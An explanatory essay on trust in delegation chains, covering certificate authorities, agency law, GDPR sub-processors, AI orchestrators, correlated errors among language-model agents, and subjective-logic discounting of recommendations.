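Reese's original system meets only the weaker standard. To meet the stronger one, the hotel that creates a permission also signs it, so "resell this room" carries Harry's signature. Reese then accepts the permission only from the hotel that signed it, and a booking made under Mike's signature is useless at Harry's hotel. The paper proves that this meets the stronger standard in a simple model of the reselling business. It is less convenient in practice because everyone along the chain has to issue new certificates when a hotel changes its signing key.

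This system is designed to pass authority down the chain. Harry must accept a valid booking from a guest he has never heard of, though the booking gives him no reason to think the guest is honest. John has a milder version of Reese's problem when Mary tells him who her helpers are. He can be certain he gave the task to Mary, but he depends on her, or on whoever passed on the list, for everyone else's names.

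### Discovering a hidden sub-delegate

Suppose John learns after the meeting that Peter ran the registration desk. He should stop treating past registration desks as evidence of what Mary can do alone, but he can stay confident in the two of them together, since he has learned nothing bad about their results.

Whether John should also think Mary less candid depends on how often a candid organiser would leave a helper unmentioned. Suppose he was 90 per cent sure she was candid. A candid organiser would leave a helper unmentioned 20 per cent of the time, because few clients care who sits at the desk, and a less candid one would do so 80 per cent of the time. After discovering Peter, John should put the probability that she is candid at 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. If Mary had agreed to name her helpers, and a candid organiser would therefore fail to do so only 2 per cent of the time,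 the probability would fall to 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.08), or about 0.18. These figures are invented, but they show that a duty to disclose, besides informing John when Mary complies, makes her silence much stronger evidence against her candour when she doesn't.

A delegate can have good reasons not to name a sub-delegate. Christianson mentions commercial confidentiality and personal privacy, since the people we trust reveal a great deal about us. Mary might also worry that John will hire Peter directly and leave her out. Alfano would still object, because he holds in *Normative trust as an equivalence relation* that trust works as it should only when it is mutual, and Mary evidently doesn't trust John with Peter's name. But she could still do excellent work for John without trusting him with it.

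A browser checks a website's identity using a certificate that ties the site's name to a public key. Browsers trust certain root authorities to issue these certificates, and a root authority can authorise another organisation, called an intermediate authority, to issue them too. In March 2015, Google found unauthorised certificates for several of its domains. They came from MCS Holdings, an Egyptian company that the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) had made an intermediate authority. All the major browsers trusted CNNIC's root certificates, so their users were depending on MCS without knowing it.

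CNNIC explained that MCS had agreed to issue certificates only for domains it had registered. MCS instead installed its key in a device that intercepts secure connections by posing as the site at the other end. This misuse happened even though CNNIC knew its sub-delegate and had agreed terms with it. Google did not believe that anyone had used the certificates outside MCS's test network, but it still stopped recognising CNNIC's root certificates. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, stopped accepting new certificates from CNNIC. Both companies held CNNIC, the delegate, responsible for choosing MCS and failing to control it.

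Mozilla requires root authorities to disclose their intermediate certificates in a public database, the Common CA Database. Intermediates that can be used to issue certificates for any website also need audits. Disclosure lets outsiders look for problems, but a technical restriction can prevent some of them. If CNNIC had written the permitted domains into MCS's certificate, browsers that enforce such limits would have rejected the certificates for Google's domains, even if the browsers' makers had never heard of MCS.

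### Subagents in law

In agency law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The Restatement of Agency is an influential summary of the American rules, and section 3.15 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to perform functions the agent has agreed to perform for the principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct, and the subagent is also the principal's agent and so owes the principal a duty of loyalty. If John's agent Mary appoints Peter as her subagent, Peter has this legal duty to John even if John has never heard of him.

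Mary can appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority. She has actual authority if she reasonably believes, from what John has communicated to her, that he wants her to appoint one. She has apparent authority if John's words or conduct lead an outsider reasonably to believe that she may act for him. Suppose John has privately asked Mary to do all the work herself, but tells Peter that she can hire whomever she likes. Mary can then make Peter a subagent, although she breaks her duty to John by doing so. This comes close to the involuntary transitivity that Christianson and Harbison reject, except that Mary's power always depends on something John has said or done.

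California's Civil Code is more specific. Under the provisions in Justia's *2005 California Civil Code Sections 2349-2351* (2005), an agent whom the principal has not forbidden to delegate may do so in four cases:

- the act is purely mechanical;
- the agent can't perform the act and the sub-agent lawfully can;
- delegation is the local custom;
- the principal has specially authorised it.

The principal has to address the matter only in the last case, so an agent can often delegate lawfully without telling him. If an agent employs a sub-agent without authority, the agent becomes the sub-agent's principal, and the original principal has no connection with the sub-agent. This rule dates from 1872, and Counsel Stack's *California § 2350* (2026) gives it in the same words. It keeps John out of a legal relationship he never authorised, but it can't undo the harm if Peter has already lost the attendees'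 card details.

The law can even treat John as knowing things that he doesn't know. In common-law countries, courts generally impute an agent's knowledge to the principal in the principal's dealings with third parties, if the knowledge relates to the agent's duties. If Mary knows that Peter has double-booked the hall, the hall's owner may be able to treat John as knowing it too. The Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025) call this a quintessential legal fiction. California has a similar rule (Justia, *Mutual Obligations Of Principals And Third Persons*, 2010). The fiction allocates losses between John and outsiders, but it doesn't help John decide whether to trust Peter, because he can't reason from facts that nobody has told him.

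### Sub-processors of personal data

European data protection law gives the principal more control. In the earlier example, a company gives its staff records to a payroll firm, which stores them with a hosting provider. The company is the controller because it decides why and how to process the data. The payroll firm is a processor, and the hosting provider is another processor, or sub-processor.

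Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires the payroll firm to get the company's written authorisation before it engages the hosting provider. The company can authorise one particular provider or sub-processors in general. If it gives general authorisation, the payroll firm must tell it about any intended addition or replacement so that the company can object.

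The payroll firm must also bind the hosting provider by contract to the same data protection obligations it has accepted. If the hosting provider fails to meet them, the payroll firm remains fully liable to the company, which gives the firm a reason to choose carefully. The company can therefore know the minimum terms of the hosting provider's work without reading the contract, though it can't tell from those terms whether the provider can meet them.

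The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, says a controller should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available at all times, even when the risk is low (*Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)*, 2024). This applies however long the chain is, according to Alston Privacy. The controller also needs a description of the processing that makes clear who is responsible for what, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend*.

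According to another law firm's summary of the opinion, Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Opinion on Processors and Guidelines on Legitimate Interests*, the first processor should propose only sub-processors that offer sufficient guarantees, but the controller makes the final decision and remains responsible for verifying those guarantees. A company therefore can't justify its choice of hosting provider just by saying that its payroll firm is excellent. Under the GDPR, it can count a certificate or an approved code of conduct as part of the evidence, but it still has to consider the hosting provider itself.

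### AI agents chosen at run time

These legal rules work best when someone chooses each sub-delegate and has time to inform the principal. An AI orchestrator can choose a subagent in the middle of a task. In a 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Anita Srinivasan considers orchestrators that can select agents from other companies. One company's agent may hand work to a second company's agent, which calls on a third company's, without a human choosing the combination. The deployer (the business using the orchestrator) may not know which agents acted for it.

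Northstar, the fictional company that automates its sales proposals, uses three agents it set up in advance. Suppose it also lets the coordinating agent find an outside pricing agent when its own is busy. The sales manager then knows that other companies' agents may set prices, but not which agent set the price in a given proposal. If the work involves personal data and the outside company counts as a sub-processor, Northstar may also have trouble with Article 28, because it can't object to a new sub-processor that starts and finishes within a few seconds. A list of approved agents would avoid this problem, but the coordinator would have fewer agents to choose from.

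Srinivasan argues that liability law is not ready for these chains. California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. She objects that the law doesn't specify which company loses this defence when three companies' systems interact. A court could perhaps deny the defence to all three, since each developed or used one of the systems, but it would still have to divide the blame.

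Existing legal doctrines would be hard to apply here. Product liability has rules for component parts, but they assume that someone chose the parts beforehand. A court would have to decide whether the orchestrator's developer had assembled a product out of agents it never selected. To hold a principal liable for an agent's acts, a court has to find someone who authorised them. The Restatement's rule on subagents is also hard to apply because it defines a subagent as a person. A court dividing responsibility among several developers needs to know what each one's agent contributed. Srinivasan thinks a claimant could rarely show this without a record of what passed between the agents.

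She therefore proposes that regulators require a log of every handover between agents. The log would record which agent acted, the instructions it received, its output, and its developer. Each agent would also need an identity that others can verify, because a log is little use if nobody can connect the agents in it to their developers. Legislators would set rules for dividing liability. They could, for example, presume that the orchestrator's developer is primarily responsible unless it can show otherwise.

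Some of the technical groundwork exists. The OpenTelemetry project has published common conventions for tracing agents' actions and their use of tools. In February 2026 the American standards agency NIST announced an initiative on AI agents that treats identity as a research priority. According to Srinivasan, a legal requirement to use such tools is still missing. She describes exchanges between agents as typically opaque and unlogged, which fits some systems better than others. Anthropic's service, for instance, lets a developer read each subagent's thread. The case for a common requirement is strongest when work passes between companies, because a deployer may have no access to the other companies' records.

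The deployer could learn from a complete log who the sub-delegates were and what instructions they had, which would help it trace an error and perhaps avoid the same agent next time. But a log of a finished task comes too late to prevent a bad choice. The developer's name is also only weak evidence of quality, because one developer may offer agents that run on very different models. If an outside agent quotes a price of $40,000 for one of Northstar's proposals, the log can show which agent produced the figure and which customer file it received, but the sales manager still has to find out whether the price is right.

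## What success of the whole task says about its parts

John may never see a record of who did what, but he usually sees how the meeting went. If it went well, he may be inclined to think well of everyone who worked on it, and one theorem of logic seems to justify this.

### From results to people

Pezlar (2026), in *Computational trust as intuitionistic knowledge*, develops a logic of trust in computer programs. He writes Tφ for trust in φ, where φ is a statement or the specification of a program. To trust φ is to have evidence that a verification of φ exists, such as a proof or a successful test, without necessarily having the verification at hand. In this logic, trust in a whole implies trust in its parts:

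T(φ ∧ ψ) → (Tφ ∧ Tψ)

Any verification of "φ and ψ" contains a verification of φ, so evidence that the first exists is also evidence that the second exists.

Let φ be "registration will get done" and ψ be "the sponsors will be found". If John trusts that both will happen, he trusts that registration will get done. But this conclusion does not involve Peter, and it would be just as true if Mary did all the work herself. Pezlar's T does not represent a truster or a trustee, and he leaves settings with several agents to future work.

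Singh's logic in *Trust as Dependence* (2011) does name the parties. One agent trusts another to bring about a result if some condition holds, as when a customer trusts a merchant to deliver if she pays. A customer who trusts the merchant to send both the goods and a warranty also trusts the merchant to send the goods, unless they have already arrived. The inference keeps the same trustee, so if John trusts Mary with registration and sponsorship, he can conclude that he trusts Mary with registration.

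Singh also has rules that involve a third agent. If John trusts Mary for a result, and Mary trusts Peter for something that guarantees it, then under suitable conditions John can trust the team of Mary and Peter. None of Singh's rules leads from trust in a team to trust in one of its members. Such a rule would be bad, because people can trust a post office to deliver their letters without trusting every postman.

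Pezlar allows a trusted program to fail, and adds a recovery function that supplies a substitute result when it does. The output has the right form either way, so someone who sees only the output can't tell whether the program worked. Mary plays much the same role, so John can't tell from a smooth registration whether Peter did well or Mary put things right.

### One subtask and a delegate who repairs it

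Part of the theorem still holds when trust comes in degrees. If the meeting can't succeed without registration, then registration is at least as likely to get done as the meeting is to succeed. The reverse inference, from parts to whole, also holds in Pezlar's logic but fails for probabilities. If two independent subtasks each have a 0.7 chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 0.49, so John could trust each at a threshold of 0.55 and still not trust the whole.

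Suppose that 90 per cent of Mary's meetings succeed and that Peter handles registration at all of them. If nobody repairs Peter's failures, he must have succeeded at every successful meeting. His success rate is therefore at least 90 per cent, and it is higher if some meetings fail even though he succeeds.

Now suppose Mary repairs some of his failures. Let p be Peter's success rate and r the share of his failures that she repairs. Peter succeeds with probability p, and with probability (1 − p)r he fails but Mary puts it right. If nothing else can go wrong, the success rate of the whole, W, is

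W = p + (1 − p)r

Solving for Peter's rate gives p = (W − r) / (1 − r). With W at 0.9, the results are:

| Share of Peter's failures that Mary repairs | Peter's success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0 |

In the bottom row, Peter never gets registration right, but nine in ten meetings still succeed. John would see the same record in all four cases.

If other things can also go wrong, registration must get done more often than meetings succeed, so the figures in the right-hand column become minimums. John doesn't need to know r exactly. If he knows that Mary is too busy to repair more than half of Peter's failures, he can conclude that Peter succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time.

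Repairs make a successful meeting less informative about Peter, but not a failed one. Suppose only registration can go wrong, and John thinks Peter's success rate is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. If Mary repairs nothing, one successful meeting raises the probability that Peter's rate is 0.9 from 0.50 to 0.64. If she repairs 80 per cent of his failures, the probability rises only to 0.52. A failed meeting lowers it to 0.17 in both cases, because Mary's repairs reduce the chance of a failed meeting by the same proportion whichever rate Peter has.

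Even a perfect record may therefore be weak evidence that Peter is reliable. If he succeeds half the time and Mary repairs nine in ten of his failures, 95 per cent of meetings succeed. The probability that ten meetings all succeed is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

The formula also treats r as fixed, but Mary's repair rate could fall if Peter got worse. She might be able to rescue one registration a year but not five.

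### Two subtasks that both have to succeed

Suppose instead that Mary repairs nothing, that a meeting needs both registration and sponsors, and that 81 per cent of meetings succeed. If Peter's and Alice's failures are independent, the product of their success rates is 81 per cent. Each could succeed 90 per cent of the time, or Peter 81 per cent and Alice 100 per cent, or Peter 95 per cent and Alice about 85 per cent. John can be sure only that each succeeds at least 81 per cent of the time.

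More meetings of the same kind won't separate the two rates. Ten thousand of them would let the principal estimate the product of the rates very precisely, but every pair of rates with that product gives the same expected number of successes.

To separate the two, John needs something to vary. Suppose Mary keeps Alice but replaces Peter with Paula, and the success rate falls to 0.72. Since Alice's rate is the same in both periods, Paula must be about 0.89 times as reliable as Peter (0.72 / 0.81). John now knows that Peter is the better registrar, but not how reliable either is.

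To do that, he needs to know at least one rate from another source. If he already knows that Paula succeeds 80 per cent of the time, Alice's rate must be 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9, and Peter's must be 0.81 / 0.9 = 0.9. He could also learn Peter's rate from a small workshop that needed registration but no sponsors, because the workshop's success rate would be the same as Peter's.

Even a substitute of unknown reliability can narrow the range. If the success rate had risen to 0.95 with Paula in Peter's place, Alice's rate would have to be at least 0.95, and Peter's could be no more than 0.81 / 0.95, or about 0.85.

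These calculations assume that only the registrar changes. In practice, Mary may watch a newcomer more closely or give her the easier meetings, and Alice may work less well with a stranger. John would also need about 350 meetings with each registrar to tell 0.81 from 0.72 by the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference). No organiser runs that many meetings, but a developer can run an AI system hundreds of times on the same kind of task and change one subagent between batches.

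### Redundant subtasks and shared failures

Sometimes a task succeeds if any one of its parts does. An orchestrator might give the same programming job to two subagents and keep whichever program passes the tests. If each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the other, the pair succeeds 99 per cent of the time, as with John's two registration firms. But the pair would do equally well if one subagent succeeded 99 per cent of the time and the other never did. So when subtasks are redundant, a high success rate for the whole doesn't guarantee any minimum success rate for a particular part. Mary's repairs are an example, since she makes the second attempt.

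Failures are often not independent, particularly among AI agents. Agents that run on the same or similar language models may all fail on the same input, and their agreement then makes the wrong answer look reliable. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this "monoculture collapse".

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly such failures correlate. They asked small models from four families questions with two possible answers and recorded each model's errors. The correlation between two agents' errors is 0 if one agent's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. It averaged 0.68 for agents on the same model and 0.40 for agents on different models.

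To show what this means for a group, they calculate how many independent agents would be worth as much as N correlated ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten agents on the same model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents, and ten on different models to about 2.2. Adding agents soon stops helping because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between agents. When ρ is 0.68, that limit is about 1.5. In a simulated prediction market, ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B were right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single copy working alone (70.2 per cent).

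Part of the cause appears to be preference optimisation, a stage of training that steers a model toward preferred answers. In one 8-billion-parameter model, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Giving ten copies of a model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations may be too high because the questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which models are especially likely to share. They tested no model with more than 70 billion parameters.

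Models from different developers can also fail together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations probably overstate how much the models have in common, because an event nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Agreement on a particular wrong answer is harder to explain that way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models and considered whether similarity between them was related to a shared developer, a shared base architecture or similar size. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the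 time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting a system's providers may therefore overstate its diversity.

Correlation changes what John can infer from the whole. Take two agents that each succeed 90 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.68 between their failures. They both fail with probability 0.1² + 0.68 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.07, compared with 0.01 if they were independent. This affects his estimates in opposite directions, depending on how the task uses the agents:

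| What the task needs | Success rate of the whole | Each agent's rate if John assumes independence | Each agent's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents succeed | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| At least one succeeds | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

John overrates the agents when both have to succeed and underrates them when one success is enough. In the second case, he will also expect too much from adding a third agent of the same kind.

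Correlation also makes repair less effective. An orchestrator may run on the same model as its subagent, as it does by default in Claude Code. It may then catch a slip that it wouldn't have made itself but miss a mistake that comes from a misconception they share. A repair rate measured on one kind of mistake may therefore be far too high for another.

### Estimating hidden services

A travel website may rely on separate flight, hotel and ground transport services that its customers can't see. If the website responds slowly, a customer doesn't know which service caused the delay. Hang and Singh, in *Trustworthy Service Selection and Composition*, try to estimate the quality of the hidden components from the quality of the composite service.

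Hang and Singh measure quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and propose two methods. The first is a Bayesian network, which represents how the quality of the composite depends on that of its components. It estimates how likely the composite is to do well when a given component does well. Expectation maximisation fills in missing observations with their expected values, then uses the completed data to improve the estimates. This method needs some observations of the components, and they say it can't estimate how trustworthy a component is on its own.

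The second method uses only the composite's quality. It assumes that each observation comes from one of the components, and that each component's quality follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Expectation maximisation then finds the curves that best fit the data, along with each component's "responsibility", the share of observations that come from it. The customer has to know how many components there are.

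Hang and Singh tested this second method on simulated services with two hidden components and 100 observations of the composite. They combined the components in several ways. The averages below follow from the true and estimated curves that they report:

| How the components form the composite | True average quality | Estimated average quality |
|---|---|---|
| One component supplies each result | 0.50 and 0.18 | 0.49 and 0.15 |
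| The two qualities are added | 0.50 and 0.14 | 0.74 and 0.60 |
| The two qualities are multiplied | 0.50 and 0.36 | 0.14 and 0.20 |

The method assumes that one component supplies each result, and it works well when this is true. The observations then form two clusters, one for each component. When the components' results are added or multiplied instead, the clusters tend to blend into one. In those cases, the fitted curves still described the composite fairly well but were badly wrong about the components. A customer who checked only the fit to the composite would have no warning of this.

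Multiplication is closest to John's case, where registration and sponsorship both have to succeed. But John has less information than the simulated customer, because he has only a list of successes and failures. If Mary used Peter at some meetings and Paula at others, graded scores might form two clusters, but successes and failures can't. Even with two clear clusters, John wouldn't know which belonged to Peter, because the model fits equally well with the names swapped.

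The method also works poorly for components that rarely affect the result. When the composite always takes the better of two results, the weaker component rarely supplies it, and Hang and Singh's estimate for that component was inaccurate. The customer can still infer from the low responsibility that the component matters little to the composite as it stands, but the inaccurate estimate would be a serious problem for someone who wanted to use the component elsewhere.

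Hang, Kalia and Singh, in *Behind the Curtain*, extend the method to services that change over time. Different sets of components can produce similar composite quality. In their example, a booking site uses a good airline service and a bad one equally often. If the two services swap quality, the site's overall performance stays the same, and the method may not detect the change.

Hang and colleagues' remedy is to use whatever the customer can see of the components, such as when each airline's results appear on a traveller's screen. They simulated two components with average qualities of 0.1 and 0.5, and let the customer observe them half the time. The prediction error was below 15 per cent for every method of combination they tested. The extra observations helped most with the component that had less influence on the result. They did not help when each result came from one component, because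 the original method already suited that case.

The extended method also discards old observations, so a component's past record doesn't hide a recent decline. When one simulated component's average fell from 0.9 to 0.1 halfway through, a shorter memory gave better predictions. No memory length helped much with a component whose quality varied at random.

All these results come from simulations. Hang and colleagues say they lacked real datasets. They leave composites with more components, or with several layers, to later work. In a real chain, the customer may not know how many components there are or how they combine.

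Hang and Singh also suggest comparing several composites that share some components, which would extend the comparison between Peter and Paula to many services at once. If two travel sites use the same hotel service but different flight services, a customer of both can learn more about each component than they could from either site alone.

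## What the delegate's recommendation is worth

John can ask Mary what she thinks of Peter instead of judging Peter by how the meeting went. She may have watched him for years, so her answer can give John evidence he couldn't collect himself. The value of her answer depends on how much she has seen and how well she judges it.

### Referral links and the functional link

A recommendation combines referral trust with functional trust. John trusts Mary as a judge of registrars (referral trust), and Mary trusts Peter as a registrar (functional trust). If John didn't know Mary, his colleague Ruth might tell him that Mary is a good judge of registrars. The chain would then have two referral links, from John to Ruth and from Ruth to Mary, before the functional link from Mary to Peter.

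John can act on the chain only if it ends in a functional link. Suppose Mary says only that Peter knows every good registrar in town. John then knows whom to ask next, but not whether Peter or anyone else can run a registration desk.

The links must also concern the same task. In *A Method for Access Authorisation Through Delegation Networks*, Jøsang, Gollmann and Au give an example in which Alice relies on Bob for childcare, while Bob relies on Eric for car repairs. Alice can't conclude that Eric would be good with her child, because nobody has vouched for him as a childminder. She can't conclude that he would fix her car well either, because she trusts Bob only with childcare.

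The owner of a computer system can pass on the right to use it through a chain of delegates. When the links cover different rights, only the rights common to all of them reach the end of the chain.

### From counts to opinions

Subjective logic is a method for calculating with trust when evidence is scarce. According to Jøsang (2016), it dates from 1997 and was first meant for trust in information security, including the systems of certification authorities that vouch for public keys.

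Its basic unit is an opinion, which consists of four numbers between 0 and 1:

- belief (b), the support for a statement such as "Peter will run registration well";
- disbelief (d), the support for its opposite;
- uncertainty (u), which Jøsang (2016), in *Subjective Logic*, describes as "vacuity of evidence";
- the base rate (a), the probability that the statement is true in the absence of any evidence.

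Belief, disbelief and uncertainty always add up to 1. To get a single probability from an opinion, one adds a share of the uncertainty to the belief, in proportion to the base rate:

expected value = b + a × u

An opinion can come from a count of past outcomes. If Peter has done well r times and badly s times, the formulas are:

b = r / (r + s + 2)

d = s / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Seven good outcomes and one bad one give the opinion (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), with an expected value of 0.8 if the base rate is 0.5. With no outcomes, uncertainty is 1 and the expected value equals the base rate. The 2 in the formulas gives the base rate as much weight as two observed outcomes. The expected value is the mean of a beta distribution, so adding new outcomes to the counts is the same as Bayesian updating.

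An opinion carries more information than a single probability. If John has seen Peter succeed at 50 registration desks out of 100, his expected value is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if he has never heard of Peter and half of all registrars do well. But seeing Peter succeed once would raise it to 0.67 in the second case and would hardly change it in the first.

### Discounting what Mary thinks

Suppose John's opinion of Mary as a recommender is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which he would hold after checking 18 of her recommendations and finding 16 right and 2 wrong. Mary's opinion of Peter is (0.9, 0, 0.1), which corresponds to 18 registration desks without a failure. All base rates are 0.5.

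John can't simply adopt Mary's opinion, because she may be wrong. He has to discount it. Jøsang, Marsh and Pope, in *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*, give three rules for doing so, and call one of them safe and conservative. On this rule, to the extent that John disbelieves in Mary as a recommender, he assumes that she doesn't know whether Peter is any good, and so he doesn't know either. If his opinion of her is (b₁, d₁, u₁) and hers of Peter is (b₂, d₂, u₂), his opinion of Peter is:

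b = b₁ × b₂

d = b₁ × d₂

u = d₁ + u₁ + b₁ × u₂

The base rate stays the same as in Mary's opinion of Peter. With the figures above, the result is:

| Opinion | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John's opinion of Mary as a recommender | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Mary's opinion of Peter as a registrar | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| John's opinion of Peter, through Mary | 0.72 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.86 |

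John's opinion of Peter, converted back into counts, is equivalent to about five good outcomes. Mary has seen eighteen, so most of her evidence is lost when she passes her opinion to John.

The expected value of 0.86 is an average of Mary's 0.95, which John weights at 0.8, and the base rate of 0.5, which he weights at 0.2. His doubts about Mary therefore do not count as disbelief in Peter. If he thought her recommendations were worthless, he would use the base rate alone, as if she had said nothing.

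The rule doesn't take into account who Peter did his good work for. He ran all 18 of Mary's desks for her, so 0.86 is John's estimate for Peter working for Mary, not for John.

### Longer chains

Now suppose John has to go through Ruth to reach Mary. His opinion of Ruth as a recommender is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the same as his earlier opinion of Mary, and Ruth has that same opinion of Mary. Applying the rule twice gives John the opinion (0.576, 0, 0.424) of Peter, with an expected value of 0.788.

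Each further recommender of this quality multiplies the belief by 0.8 and moves the expected value closer to the base rate. The last column below shows the same chains when Mary's message is a warning, (0, 0.9, 0.1), instead of praise.

| Recommenders | Belief after praise | Expected value after praise, base rate 0.5 | Expected value after praise, base rate 0.2 | Expected value after a warning, base rate 0.5 |
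|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

Warnings fade just as praise does. After ten recommenders, the difference between "Peter is excellent" and "Peter is hopeless" has shrunk to about 0.10.

In a long chain, the base rate therefore largely determines the outcome. Jøsang and colleagues rely on the threshold for granting access to limit the length of a chain, because the expected value falls as the chain grows. But if everyone in the chain speaks well of the next person, the expected value never falls below the base rate. With a threshold of 0.55 and a base rate of 0.6, John would accept a registrar at the end of a chain of any length, as well as one he knew nothing about. He can avoid this by also setting a maximum for uncertainty.

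A base rate can matter at the start of a chain too. *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources* (Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller, 2015) describes a traveller, Alice, who asks a local man to recommend a restaurant. She knows nothing about him, but locals usually give good advice. Under the conservative rule, she would ignore him because her belief in him is zero. The paper's rule instead multiplies the recommended opinion by her expected value for the recommender, which includes the base rate. For John, this means multiplying Mary's opinion by 0.85 instead of 0.8, which gives (0.765, 0, 0.235) and an expected value of about 0.88.

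They call this rule "uncertainty-favouring", but the earlier paper by Jøsang, Marsh and Pope used that name for the conservative rule. Jøsang and colleagues described this rule under another name and cautioned that a visitor who believes 99 per cent of a town's citizens are honest can become almost certain of something because a complete stranger said it. They suggest using the rule only for the last link of a chain. John would face the same danger if he assumed, without data, that event organisers nearly always judge registrars well.

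### Recommendations that share evidence

Mary and Ruth may both recommend Peter to John directly. If each has the opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1) of Peter and John discounts both opinions as before, John gets (0.72, 0, 0.28) twice. His next step should depend on where Mary and Ruth got their opinions.

If Mary and Ruth watched Peter at different events, Jøsang and colleagues add up the outcomes behind the two opinions. If they watched him at the same events, the rule is to take the average. If the events partly overlap, the method averages the shared part and adds the rest. For John, the results are:

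| Shared evidence | John's opinion of Peter | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.84, 0, 0.16) | 0.92 |
| Half | (0.79, 0, 0.21) | 0.90 |
| All | (0.72, 0, 0.28) | 0.86 |

The error from ignoring shared evidence grows with the number of recommenders. If four people all watched the same 18 desks and John treated their recommendations as independent, he would count the equivalent of more than 20 good outcomes, which is more than 18 desks could provide.

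Averaging errs slightly in the other direction. When Ruth confirms what Mary told him about the same 18 desks, John learns nothing new about Peter's work, but he has less reason to fear that Mary misremembered or misreported it. He could reasonably move some way from 0.86 towards Mary's own 0.95, but shouldn't go beyond it.

In a larger group, one person's opinion can be mistaken for a consensus. In an example from Jøsang, Marsh and Pope, one person gives six others an opinion, and they recommend it to one another without saying where it came from. Every opinion in the example, including their opinions of one another, is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The last person to hear it ends up with (0.76, 0.11, 0.13), a stronger belief than the originator held. If he had counted only what he heard from the originator, he would have had (0.49, 0.07, 0.44).

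Counting a shared link more than once causes a similar error. Suppose two colleagues independently tell John that Mary is a good judge, and Mary recommends Peter. John has two reasons to trust Mary's judgement but only one opinion of Peter. He should combine what his colleagues said about Mary and apply the result to her opinion once. With the figures used here, that gives an expected value of 0.83, whereas treating each colleague's route to Peter as separate gives 0.87. With enough colleagues, the second method would make John certain of Peter on Mary's word alone. Jøsang and colleagues avoid this by writing a network of delegations so that each link appears only once.

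John can make this mistake even if he asks only Mary. He has watched ten of her meetings run smoothly and takes this as some evidence that registration went well. Mary then tells him that Peter is excellent, based on the same ten meetings. Her opinion adds detail because she saw more of what happened at them than he did, but it isn't evidence from ten more meetings.

Shared evidence is often hard to detect. John can ask each recommender how they know, and Mary's answer may show that she is repeating what Ruth told her. A shared mistake is harder to detect when two AI agents run on the same model, because they can both make it without any contact.

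### When recommenders disagree

Suppose instead that Ruth calls Peter hopeless, while Mary calls him excellent. At least one of them is wrong, so John has a reason to lower his trust in them as recommenders before he combines their views. In *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources*, the size of the reduction depends on a degree of conflict:

degree of conflict = difference between the two expected values × (1 − u₁) × (1 − u₂)

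Here u₁ and u₂ are the uncertainties of the two discounted opinions. A disagreement between people who know little therefore has little effect. The recommender whose opinion is more uncertain loses more trust.

If Ruth's opinion of Peter is (0, 0.9, 0.1), and John trusts her as much as he trusts Mary, Ruth's discounted opinion has an expected value of 0.12 and Mary's has 0.88. The degree of conflict between them is about 0.45. Because the two opinions are equally uncertain, John reduces his trust in both women equally, and his expected value for each as a recommender falls from 0.85 to 0.66.

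Jøsang and colleagues tested the method on simulated advisers by measuring the correlation between how much trust it took from an adviser and how mistaken that adviser's advice was. For advisers of random quality, the correlation was 0.33. It rose to 0.77 when the adviser whose trust was being revised gave true advice only 10 per cent of the time and the other did so 90 per cent of the time. With the qualities reversed it was −0.05, so when a bad adviser contradicted a good one, the method tended very slightly to take more trust from the good one when its advice was less mistaken. John therefore benefits from a second opinion mainly when he has independent reason to think the second person is a good judge.

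### Sincerity and skill

Falcone and Castelfranchi object that Jøsang's approach covers a recommender's sincerity but not their skill as a judge. They base this objection on one sentence, which equates disbelief in a recommender with thinking that they consistently recommend the opposite of their real opinion.

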